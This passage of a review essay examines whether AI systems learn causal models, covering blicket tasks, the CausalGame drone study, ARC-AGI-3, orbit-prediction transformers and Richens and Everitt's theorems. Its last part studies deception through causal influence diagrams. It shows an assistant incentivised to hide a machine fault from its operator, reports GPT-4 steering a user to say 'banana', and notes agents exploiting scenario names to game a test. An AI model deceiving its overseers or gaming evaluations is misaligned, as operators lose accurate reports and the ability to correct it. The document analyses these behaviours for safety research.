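The physicist David Deutsch (2011) argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that we can't change their details without spoiling them. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves whenever her daughter has to return to the underworld. A different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because any alternative would also have to explain why Australia has summer during the European winter. The idea of a tilted axis isn't contained in any table of temperatures, and Deutsch concludes that people guess at explanations and use data to reject the bad ones, rather than extracting explanations from data. If he is right, a system that only learns patterns from data will never produce a new explanation.

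Deutsch's point about data, which resembles the causal hierarchy theorem, is stronger than his assumption that a system trained on data can only give back what it extracted. A language model can produce thousands of guesses, including some that nobody has written down, and with the right equipment it can test them. Deutsch could reply that nearly all possible guesses are worthless, and that people find good ones by some method no one yet understands. That may be true, but then we have to look at how good the models' guesses are. Deutsch believes that computers could create explanations once somebody works out how people do it.

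Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times essay, that machine-learning programs describe and predict but do not explain, and that these programs cannot tell the possible from the impossible. In their example, "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity.

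This argument doesn't show that how a system learns limits what it can do. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, but having an explanation might help it predict. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces explanations. There is also evidence against the claim about possibility, since Lepori and colleagues found that models' internal states separate improbable events from impossible ones fairly well.

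Floridi and colleagues accept that language models seem to perform weak abduction. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then choose the battery. In their view, the chatbot is still only stringing likely words together. They also criticize models for "over-abduction", or offering an explanation when they should decline to give one. The CausalDS results support this criticism, because some models declined only about half of the unanswerable questions.

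The weakest premise here seems to be that choosing words by probability excludes inferring a cause. Floridi and colleagues note that medical programs can diagnose patients by calculating which disease is most probable given the symptoms, so a statistical process can be a way of reaching the best explanation. Their account is also hard to test on familiar problems. When a model does well, they suggest that it may have seen many similar examples, and when it fails, they take this as a sign that it lacks understanding. A fairer test would use a cause that nobody has written about, which is easiest to get by inventing one.

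### Finding the blickets

Developmental psychologists have long used such a test with children. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on top of it. In the standard version, two of the four objects are blickets. The machine follows either a disjunctive rule, where one blicket is enough to light it, or a conjunctive rule, where both are needed. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and, in versions for adults and language models, often the rule as well.

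There are six possible pairs and two rules, so the player starts with 12 hypotheses. A perfect experimenter never needs more than four tests. She might begin by putting any two objects on the machine, because six of the hypotheses predict that it will light up and six that it won't. Trying the objects one at a time is more natural but works badly under a conjunctive rule, because the machine stays dark all four times. That reveals the rule but leaves all six pairs possible.

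Adults who only watch someone else's tests are bad at spotting conjunctive rules. Adults did much better in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Richards, Gopnik and Precup, 2026), where they chose their own tests, although they still needed more tests for conjunctive rules. Some of the best language models came close to the adults' accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently and had similar trouble with conjunctive rules. Children may not share this weakness. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took about 12 actions on average whether or not the rule was conjunctive.

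Language models may also choose tests that are likely to confirm their first guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measured this confirmation bias with blickets, by comparing how many of a model's tests fitted its current hypothesis with how many did not. For example, a model that suspects object A might try A with B, A with C and A with D. The machine lights up each time, and the model never learns that B would have worked alone.

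These faults make models slower but don't always stop them from getting the answer. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that every agent solved the basic conjunctive and disjunctive versions in every run. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat causal facts, because no text says which objects are the blickets in a new game. But this is a very limited kind of discovery, because the experimenter has already listed the possible causes. The player only has to eliminate the wrong ones and doesn't have to think of a new cause, such as a tilted axis.

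### Drones that survive by losing their antennas

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the cause harder to guess. They asked 30 language models to design drones for a dangerous mission by choosing how much armour to put on each part. Each language model could fly up to 200 test drones, in at most ten batches, before submitting one design. The researchers then flew 1,000 copies of that design. A hidden structural causal model determined which drones survived.

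In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that let the enemy find the drone. The best design leaves the antenna without armour, so that storms break it early and the drone goes unnoticed, and about 82% of drones survive. But the flight records cover only drones that came back, many of them with damaged antennas, and a designer who sees this damage may want to add armour. The records are misleading because of selection bias, in which the way cases enter the data creates a false pattern.

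Two of the runs show what the task requires. The model gpt-oss-120b first guessed that armour on the antenna would help, but only 6 of 10 drones survived. When it removed the armour completely, 17 of 20 survived. It concluded that the antenna's signals were giving the drones away, and 82.5% of its final fleet survived. Another model, MiMo-V2-Flash, also saw survival fall when it added armour to the antenna, but it decided that the other parts needed more armour too. Only 53% of its fleet survived.

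The first run looks like abduction followed by a test. The model worked out that an unexpected result arose because radio signals can reveal a position. It didn't invent this mechanism, which was certainly described in its training data. Doctors do something similar when they recognise a known disease behind unusual symptoms.

Most runs went less well. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, with 68.0% of drones surviving, compared with 49.0% for the unchanged starting design and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. In about 10% of the antenna runs, the model found a good low setting for the antenna and then submitted a much higher one. The models also seem to handle selection bias poorly, since average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the researchers removed it. The study covers models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra.

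Chen and colleagues also had other language models grade each agent's explanation. On each measure of causal reasoning, only 5% to 7% of runs earned full marks. These figures probably underestimate the agents' causal reasoning, because the graders saw only the agent's closing reflection and a summary of its actions, and the published instructions told the agent to maximise survival. In one of the three published sample gradings, the grader gave zero for identifying the mechanism because it had not received a description of the true one.

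A good survival rate doesn't prove understanding either. In a second group of scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference brings drones down and is worst at low altitude, so altitude looks like the cause. The Victorian statistician William Farr similarly mistook altitude for the cause of cholera, which was more common on low ground because the water there was contaminated. In four of the six ordinary versions, putting the maximum armour on every part won every time, without any reasoning.

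#### When the environment changes

In a seventh version of the interference scenario, conditions change between the test flights and the final one. Average survival was 32.7%, compared with 60% to 71% in the other six. The models may have learned a correlation that stopped holding, and a system that understood the cause might have coped.

The scores don't fit that explanation very well. All 30 models scored between 31% and 35% after the change, although they had ranged from 40% to 80% in the basic antenna scenario. If poor reasoning were responsible, the better models should have lost less. Chen and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the best possible score after the change, so the scenario itself may have kept any model from scoring much higher.

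In another scenario, storms affect 70% of test flights but only 30% of final ones, and antenna armour that saves drones in storms loses most of them in clear weather. According to the published equations, even the ideal design for the test conditions would let only about 30% to 40% of the final fleet survive. The models averaged 25%. The instructions don't mention that the weather will change, so even an agent that knew exactly how storms affect a drone would have no reason to design for fewer of them. A better experiment would announce the new weather and test whether the agent changes its design without more test flights.

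Some agents found out about the change through a gap in the software rather than by experiment. One read the scenario's name and correctly guessed from it that the environment would shift. Agents across several models found such names, which raised survival in the affected trials by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues closed the gap before collecting their main results.

### Games without instructions

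The blicket and drone tasks have a stated goal, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has no stated rules or goal. The player has to find out what each action does, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the puzzles.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was 0.5%. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is the fair score to compare with March's. Astra also scored 99.9% with another harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The gap suggests that many of Astra's failures with the standard harness came from losing track of earlier observations. Keeping track of observations is part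 of doing science, but it is a different skill from thinking of the right hypothesis.

Current methods now score well above zero on such tasks, contrary to what some critics expected. But a puzzle designer chose rules that people could discover in a reasonable time, and the game responds promptly and reliably to every action. Scientists have neither advantage when they study nature. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can form and test hypotheses about a small artificial world, but weaker evidence that it can do so about diseases or particles.

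### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on mass and distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network would take the same step from prediction to explanation.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

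To find out what else it had learned, the researchers looked at its inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern a learner favours when the data leave several possibilities open. Their method is easiest to follow with the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled sequences, and see what it guesses for the rest. They repeat this with many different labellings. If the network keeps track of the board, it should pass two tests:

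- It should usually give the same guess for two sequences that lead to the same board: P(same guess | same board) should be high.
- It should often give different guesses for sequences that lead to different boards: P(different guess | different boards) should also be high.

A network that always outputs 1 passes the first test but fails the second. A perfect score on each test is 1. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Still, the move the trained network rated most likely was legal about 90% of the time. The trained network seems to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is enough to predict a move but discards other information about the board.

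The orbit network had a similar problem. Its guesses didn't follow the masses, positions and velocities that matter in Newton's theory. The researchers trained it further to predict gravitational force, then used a formula-search program to find the law behind its answers. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where the *m*s are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five left out distance. With a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

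A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the sun, so the orbits reveal very little about a planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, so the test may have been unfair. Vafa and colleagues took several precautions against this. In one test, they rescaled the forces within each solar system to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. In another, they gave the network two of the correct forces for each system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and again got a nonsensical law.

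This is the best experimental support for the distinction Chomsky and his co-authors drew. A system can predict almost perfectly without having anything like the correct explanation, so accurate prediction alone is poor evidence that it has found it.

The orbit result tells us less about larger models. Ellipses were enough for the network's only task, so learning the law of gravity would have removed almost no error. A larger network would probably not have learned it either, for the same reason. Newton wanted one theory for planets and falling objects, and a common explanation is likewise more useful to a model trained on many kinds of problems. Large language models are also trained on text that includes Newton's law, so asking them for it doesn't test whether they can discover it. A convincing test would need a world with different physics and several tasks that only the right law connects.

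What researchers build into a network also affects what it learns. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks further into why gravity failed to emerge and argues that inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns, where a world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict what follows from states and actions. This role for inductive biases fits the lesson of the causal hierarchy theorem that learning causes from observations takes assumptions as well as data.

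### The discoveries claimed in 2026

AI companies now say their models are making discoveries in mathematics and science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the manuscript's claim. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to check them.

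If the proofs hold up and the theorems are new, the model has found something that was not in its training text. That would count against the view, which Pearl still defended in January, that language models can only summarise what people have written. But mathematics has no causes to discover, and a proof can show that a theorem is true without giving much idea why, for example by working through thousands of separate cases. The growing square of dots, by contrast, explains the pattern in the odd numbers. Over the coming months or years, we can find out whether any of the manuscripts explain their theorems in this way by watching whether mathematicians can use the ideas to solve other problems.

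The model could deserve credit for a proof even if people chose the problem, since mathematicians often work on problems that others posed. To judge how much it did alone, outsiders would need to know what hints it received, how many attempts failed, and who selected the attempts that OpenAI published.

Biology is closer to the kind of discovery Pearl has in mind, because someone has to find out what an enzyme does and how. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic said Claude had helped make such a discovery. The New York Times then asked who deserved the credit in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

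Even if the enzyme system is entirely new to science, it may be little evidence of Claude's ability to find explanations. If the Copenhagen findings already contained the main idea, Claude may have just summarised it or filled in details. If they contained only puzzling observations, and Claude proposed the mechanism that explained them, Claude performed the abduction, even if people did all the laboratory work. The dated conversations and the group's earlier notes could help show which happened.

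A better way to test future claims would be to record what the scientists know and suspect before the model proposes a hypothesis, and then run an experiment for which that hypothesis and the scientists' best guess predict different results.

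## Whether capable agents must contain causal models

Even a well-documented discovery shows only that a model found one cause on one occasion. Another argument for causal knowledge is based on ordinary competence. A system that knows only associations should make mistakes when those associations change, so one that keeps making good decisions through many such changes must have learned something about causes. If that is right, we can infer causal knowledge from performance, however the system was designed and trained.

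The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, is much weaker than its common reading, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. A controller that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy the theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) comes closer to the common reading by proving that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

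### Regret and distribution shifts

Regret measures how far an agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, given the same information:

regret = average score of the best policy − average score of the agent's policy

A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. In the hospital example, a forecaster who knows each patient's severity and treatment can correctly predict the outcome for at most 67% of patients, so a program that gets 64% right has a regret of three percentage points.

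A distribution shift is a change that makes the cases an agent faces statistically different from those it was trained on. For example, if the hospital starts treating everyone, the recovery rate among treated patients rises from 58% to 70%, but a program that learned only the association between treatment and recovery would keep predicting 58%.

Richens and Everitt model these shifts as interventions. The simplest kind, a local intervention, sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as flipping a switch. They also allow mixtures, which make one change with probability *q* and a different change otherwise. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

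- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values and no causal loops, and the list of variables includes every common cause.
- The agent's decision affects its score but not the other things that the score depends on. Forecasting fits this description, because a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Most robotics does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one decision were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything.
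- The agent's regret stays below some limit after every local intervention and every mixture of them, including interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.

The theorem has exceptions of measure zero, as the causal hierarchy theorem does. For example, a variable might affect how widely the scores vary but not their average, so it would never change the best decision.

The agent can know which change has happened. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor who ranks patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't start by making random decisions to see what happens. To do well immediately, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees.

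### Reading a probability off a decision

The proof treats the agent as a measuring instrument. For example, if we force light X on in the two-light control panel, light Y comes on with probability 0.9 if X controls it (wiring A), but only 0.5 if a hidden signal controls both (wiring B).

Suppose an agent that can't see the lights has to guess whether Y is on. It scores 3 points for correctly guessing "on", 1 point for correctly guessing "off", and nothing for a wrong guess. We want to find *p*, the probability that Y is on when we force X on, but we can observe only the agent's guesses.

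It isn't enough to force X on and see what the agent guesses, because "on" is the better guess under both wirings. We need a situation in which the two guesses are almost equally good:

1. With probability *q*, we force X on and leave Y alone. Otherwise, we force Y off.
2. We tell the agent the value of *q* and record its guess.
3. We raise *q* from zero until the guess changes from "off" to "on".

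Y is on with probability *qp*, so guessing "on" earns 3*qp* points on average and guessing "off" earns 1 − *qp*. The two averages are equal when *qp* = 1/4, so a perfect agent switches its guess at *q* = 1/(4*p*). This switching point is 27.8% under wiring A and 50% under wiring B. If we see the agent switch at 27.8%, we can infer that *p* is 0.9.

A similar test with X forced off puts the probability that Y is on at 0.1 under wiring A and 0.5 under wiring B. This probability depends on what we do to X under wiring A but not under wiring B, so X affects Y only under wiring A. The full proof applies this method first to the variables that directly affect the agent's score, then to their causes, and so on until it has recovered the whole causal diagram and its probabilities.

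Watching the panel can't reveal its wiring, so an agent that switches at the right point must have learned about the wiring another way, perhaps from experiments, a note inside the panel or an assumption its designers built in. The theorem applies however the agent learned this, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal structure, no training method can make an agent robust to all these changes.

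Real agents make mistakes, which make our estimate of *p* less precise. If our agent loses up to 0.1 points on average, it could switch between 25% and 30.6% under wiring A, so we would estimate *p* to be between 0.82 and 1. Under wiring B, the estimate would be between 0.45 and 0.56, so we could still tell the panels apart. If the agent loses up to 0.3 points, it could switch at 36% under either wiring, and this test could no longer distinguish them.

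In general, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered diagram may leave out weak causal links but contains no false ones. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two variables, one of which caused the other. When they let the agents' regret reach 30% of the difference in average score between the two possible decisions, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the decisions came from a program rather than trained agents. It calculated the best decision and chose at random when the alternative was within the permitted regret. The result shows that the method can cope with imperfect decisions, but it isn't evidence about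 what trained networks contain.

### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, which excludes most of the systems that people call agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see the full current state and can get from any state to any other.

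Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state in the next step, or to reach it eventually. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, *δ*, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to the given depth is at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

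The theorem shows that such an agent's choices determine, to within some error, the probability of each possible next state after any action in any state. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model because a system that has them can predict what follows from its actions.

Here the proof varies the goal instead of the environment. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability *p* = 0.8, and the robot will push it 100 times, returning to its starting position after each attempt. Its goal is either to flash a green lamp and then open the door at most *k* times, or to flash a red lamp and then open it more than *k* times. The robot can't control how many pushes succeed, so it should flash the colour that matches the likelier outcome. If *k* is 50, a perfect robot flashes red. As we raise *k*, it switches to green at 80, the median number of openings, so we can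 infer that *p* is about 0.8.

The error in an estimate made this way is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

A hundred pushes correspond to a goal depth of 201. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the estimate of the door's 0.8 probability would be off by at most 0.042. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 might have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if that rate held for goals of depth 2,001, the error would be at most 0.04. An agent that achieves very long goals even occasionally must therefore know its environment accurately.

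This holds less well for rare events. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the estimate of that probability held by the agent with the 0.1 failure rate and goals of depth 201 could be off by 0.003, three times the true value. The agent could be very competent by this standard and still have almost no information about how likely the accident is.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pushing a door is better than pulling it, the agent will push whether pushing works 80% of the time or 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that even rough limits on these probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices. The agent might have a world model, but it doesn't need one.

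The agent that guessed about light Y also made one-step decisions, but we could still infer probabilities from them because we could adjust *q* in small steps and compare the unknown probability with a known one. When the environment is fixed, the number of door openings, *k*, takes the place of *q*, and an agent can only bet on that number if its goals have many steps.

The recovered world model also leaves out some causal relations. Suppose the robot can press a button that resets the two lights on the panel but has no other control over them. To plan well, it needs to know how likely each combination of lights is after a press, for example that both come on 45% of the time. These probabilities are the same under wirings A and B, so the robot doesn't need to know whether X controls Y. But if someone might force X on, the robot would need to know which wiring it has. Richens and colleagues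 conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The researchers tested their method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and about 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, so the method may work under weaker conditions. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model already known to be there, and leaves open whether agents without a built-in model develop one.

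### Do current models meet the conditions?

The evidence so far suggests that current language models don't meet the 2024 theorem's condition for the world in general. In CausalDS, some models declined only about half of the questions that the data couldn't answer, so they would presumably make confident mistakes when a change raised such a question. GPT-6 Astra's 90% pass rate on the hard exam is closer to what the theorem requires, but it is an average over a sample of problems. The theorem assumes that regret stays low after every change, and an agent can have a good average while failing badly after one kind of change.

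Success in an unfamiliar environment also doesn't necessarily show that an agent knew the causal structure beforehand, since it may have been able to experiment after every change. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, for example, but it could learn how each game worked by playing it. Richens and Everitt's conclusion applies to agents that have to adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and information about what has changed. CausalGame doesn't test this either, since its agents didn't know that the weather would change.

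The theory also has gaps. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, but they haven't proved it. The 2025 theorem covers such agents, but only if they can observe everything relevant. Chatbots and robots usually can't, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't observe.

The theorem's conclusion may still hold in part for real systems. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes will have learned a less complete causal model. If so, a model that performs well when software changes but badly when a patient's treatment changes has probably learned more about the causes of crashes than about the causes of recovery. This is a plausible conjecture, but neither theorem covers these intermediate cases.

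### Containing a model and reasoning with it

In both papers, to say that an agent has learned something means that we could work it out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Block's imaginary table shows how large this gap could be. Suppose such a table listed the best guess about light Y for every percentage *q* from 0 to 100. We could look up where "off" changes to "on" and calculate that *p* is about 0.9. The table would contain the probability in the theorem's sense, but we would have to do the algebra to find it, and nothing in the table would represent the relay or either light.

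The theorems therefore don't establish that the agent's answers come from internal states that represent the causal structure, and genuine causal reasoning requires such states. The best reason to expect them is that a table listing the right decision for every combination of changes would be too large to store. A compact causal model that generates those decisions is more realistic, though rough shortcuts might also do well enough.

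Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and many other systems, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. In this broad sense, the claim that general agents contain world models doesn't imply that they imagine the consequences of their actions before choosing.

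Recovering a model from behaviour has two advantages over reading hidden states. It requires only the agent's choices, so outsiders could in principle use it on a commercial system whose internals are secret. It also avoids the doubt about whether a probe found the model in the network or computed it itself. But it can underestimate what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly.

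Richens and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning in experiments that change a network's hidden states and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They argue that expecting a match assumes the network has a causal world model. That seems too harsh on experiments like the one in which Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude. The researchers didn't have to assume that the answer would change to match, and in many of their trials it didn't. Such experiments can provide evidence about how a system arrives at its decisions, which the theorems do not.

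### How much of the world the model covers

The 2024 theorem recovers only the variables that influence the agent's score, either directly or through what the agent observes. Under wiring B, an agent that can't see X and is scored only on its guesses about Y must know how the hidden signal affects Y, but it doesn't need to know that the signal also controls X. It can therefore have zero regret without knowing why the two lights agree.

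A medical system could similarly have an excellent causal model of recovery and a poor one of how hospitals spend money. If people use a system for many different tasks, more variables affect its score, so it needs to know more of the world's causal structure to do well on every task. The theorem doesn't show that a system skilled at one task also has the causal knowledge the others require.

The recovered model also stops at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. An agent could make perfect decisions about future patients without knowing whether a particular patient who recovered would have got better without treatment, because the same decisions are best under both versions of the hospital's recovery equation. It also wouldn't have to be good at choosing which cause to mention to her family.

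Within these limits, the theorems support the conclusion that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions across a wide range of changes, without relearning after each one, its choices encode a causal model of whatever affects its success. If they encode no such model, its decisions must become much worse after at least one of those changes, though the theorems don't identify which one.

Richens and Everitt cite research finding that the accurate predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, hadn't improved our understanding of how proteins fold. If their theorem applies to systems like AlphaFold, either its accuracy depends on conditions staying much as they were in its training data, or someone could extract a causal account of folding from its predictions.

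The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits is a clearer example of competence without the right causal model. If we told an astronomer that a star's mass was about to double, she could use Newton's law to calculate the planets' new paths in advance. The network would presumably need data on part of the new orbits before it could predict the rest.

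## What causal reasoning adds to planning, deception and the pursuit of goals

An AI system that can work out how its operator would react to a false report might be able to do a great deal with that knowledge, unlike an astronomer who can work out how the planets would move if the sun doubled in mass. Whether this ability makes the system more dangerous depends on the kind of harm, because some harms require no causal reasoning and others are hardly possible without it.

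### Which dangers need which level

| Route to serious harm | Highest level of the causal hierarchy the system itself needs |
|---|---|
| Accidents from misleading correlations | Association |
| Misuse by people | Often only association |
| Long plans in unfamiliar settings | Intervention |
| Deception | Little beyond association for a habit picked up in training, intervention for a new lie, counterfactual for a lie that survives checking |
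| Influence over its own training | Intervention |
| Faster scientific or weapons research | Intervention, usually with discovery as well |

Accidents from misleading correlations happen because a system reasons too little about causes. If a program had learned only that treated patients in the hospital example recover less often than untreated ones, it might advise the doctors to stop treating patients, and fewer would recover.

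In many kinds of misuse, a person does the causal reasoning. For example, a fraudster chooses the victims, predicts what will frighten them and asks a chatbot only for fluent messages. The chatbot's own causal reasoning starts to matter when the person doesn't know how to plan the crime.

In a familiar setting, a system can repeat what worked before, but in an unfamiliar one it has to predict the results of actions it has never taken there. Small errors also add up over a long plan. If each of 20 steps works 95% of the time, the whole plan works only 36% of the time, so predicting each step modestly better can make a long plan feasible.

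Research also requires causal reasoning. A model can recite a published method from memory, but to find out why an experiment keeps failing, it has to guess at causes and test those guesses. This applies to research on both vaccines and weapons.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out when a system would gain by influencing something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a causal graph with three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (which determine the system's score) and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides, and the other arrows show what causes what. Adding equations and probabilities, as in a structural causal model, lets researchers calculate scores.

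Suppose an AI assistant monitors a factory machine. The assistant can see whether the machine has a fault, and it sends the operator either "fault" or "all clear". The operator stops the machine if she thinks it is faulty and otherwise keeps it running. If left running, a faulty machine will finish today's batch but break down next week. The developers give the assistant 10 points if the batch is finished today and 1 point if its report is correct.

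The diagram contains this path:

report → operator's belief → machine runs or stops → score

When there is a fault, the assistant can expect these scores:

| | It reports "fault" | It reports "all clear" |
|---|---|---|
| The operator acts on the report | 1 | 10 |
| The operator keeps the machine running whatever the report | 11 | 10 |

The operator normally acts on the report, so the assistant's best policy is to hide the fault.

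Everitt and colleagues call this kind of motive an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one on a variable X if, for some decision *d* and for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], given what the agent knows.

Here U is the score, and U(X_d) is the score if X took the value that decision *d* would have given it while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. In our example, the assistant reports "all clear" and earns 10. If the operator nevertheless believed what she would have believed after a report of "fault", she would stop the machine and the assistant would earn nothing. Her belief affects the score, so the assistant has an incentive to control it.

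Calculating this requires a counterfactual, but we can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive can exist only if a path runs from the decision through X to the score. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities produces the incentive.

The developers could therefore improve the design by scoring the assistant only on whether its report matches the findings of an engineer who inspects the machine every evening. The report would still change what the operator believes, but her belief would no longer affect the score, so the assistant would have no incentive to mislead her. This works only if the engineer inspects the machine whatever the operator believes. If he comes only when she suspects a fault, and reports that nobody checks count as correct, her belief affects the score again.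 The assistant could then get full marks by always sending "all clear".

Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Such a system may raise its score by making users more emotional, because emotional users may be easier to predict. The developers could instead score it on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Influencing the user would then not raise its score, provided that those predictions don't already include the effects of earlier posts.

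The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. If the developers raised the bonus for a correct report to 12 points, the assistant would do better to report the fault, but it would still have an incentive to control the operator's belief, because it would earn 22 points if it could report the fault and still have her think the machine was sound. The diagrams can also miss an incentive if they leave out a relevant path. If the operator rates the assistant at the end of the month and developers use her ratings in training, her opinion affects the score again.

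An incentive also does not show that a particular system can reason about it. Reinforcement learning could teach the assistant to send "all clear" because those reports earned more points, even if the assistant did not represent the operator or her beliefs.

### When an agent intends an outcome

We need a definition of intention before we can say that the assistant hid the fault *in order to* keep the machine running. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway.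 But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

More formally, suppose an agent follows policy π. It intends a set of outcomes Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy it. The second requirement keeps irrelevant side effects out.

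In our example, the assistant earns 10 points by hiding the fault. If the machine were sure to keep running, it would earn 11 by reporting the fault. Because reporting would then earn more, the assistant intends to keep the machine running. It doesn't intend next week's breakdown, because hiding the fault would still earn more than reporting it if the breakdown were certain. A system can do enormous damage without intending any, as a side effect of something it does intend.

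Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. They also prove that intention requires the same kind of path in the diagram as an instrumental control incentive does. Because outsiders can rarely examine an agent's causal model, Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition, based on whether the agent would change what it does if the outcome were guaranteed.

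Researchers tested GPT-4 for intention by telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 hinted with the intention of making the user say "banana".

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive in English. They also consider that it may have recognised this all along, but gave more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive. The test can't distinguish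 these explanations, because the added sentence named the explosive as well as saying that the user already knew how to make it.

#### The thermostat objection

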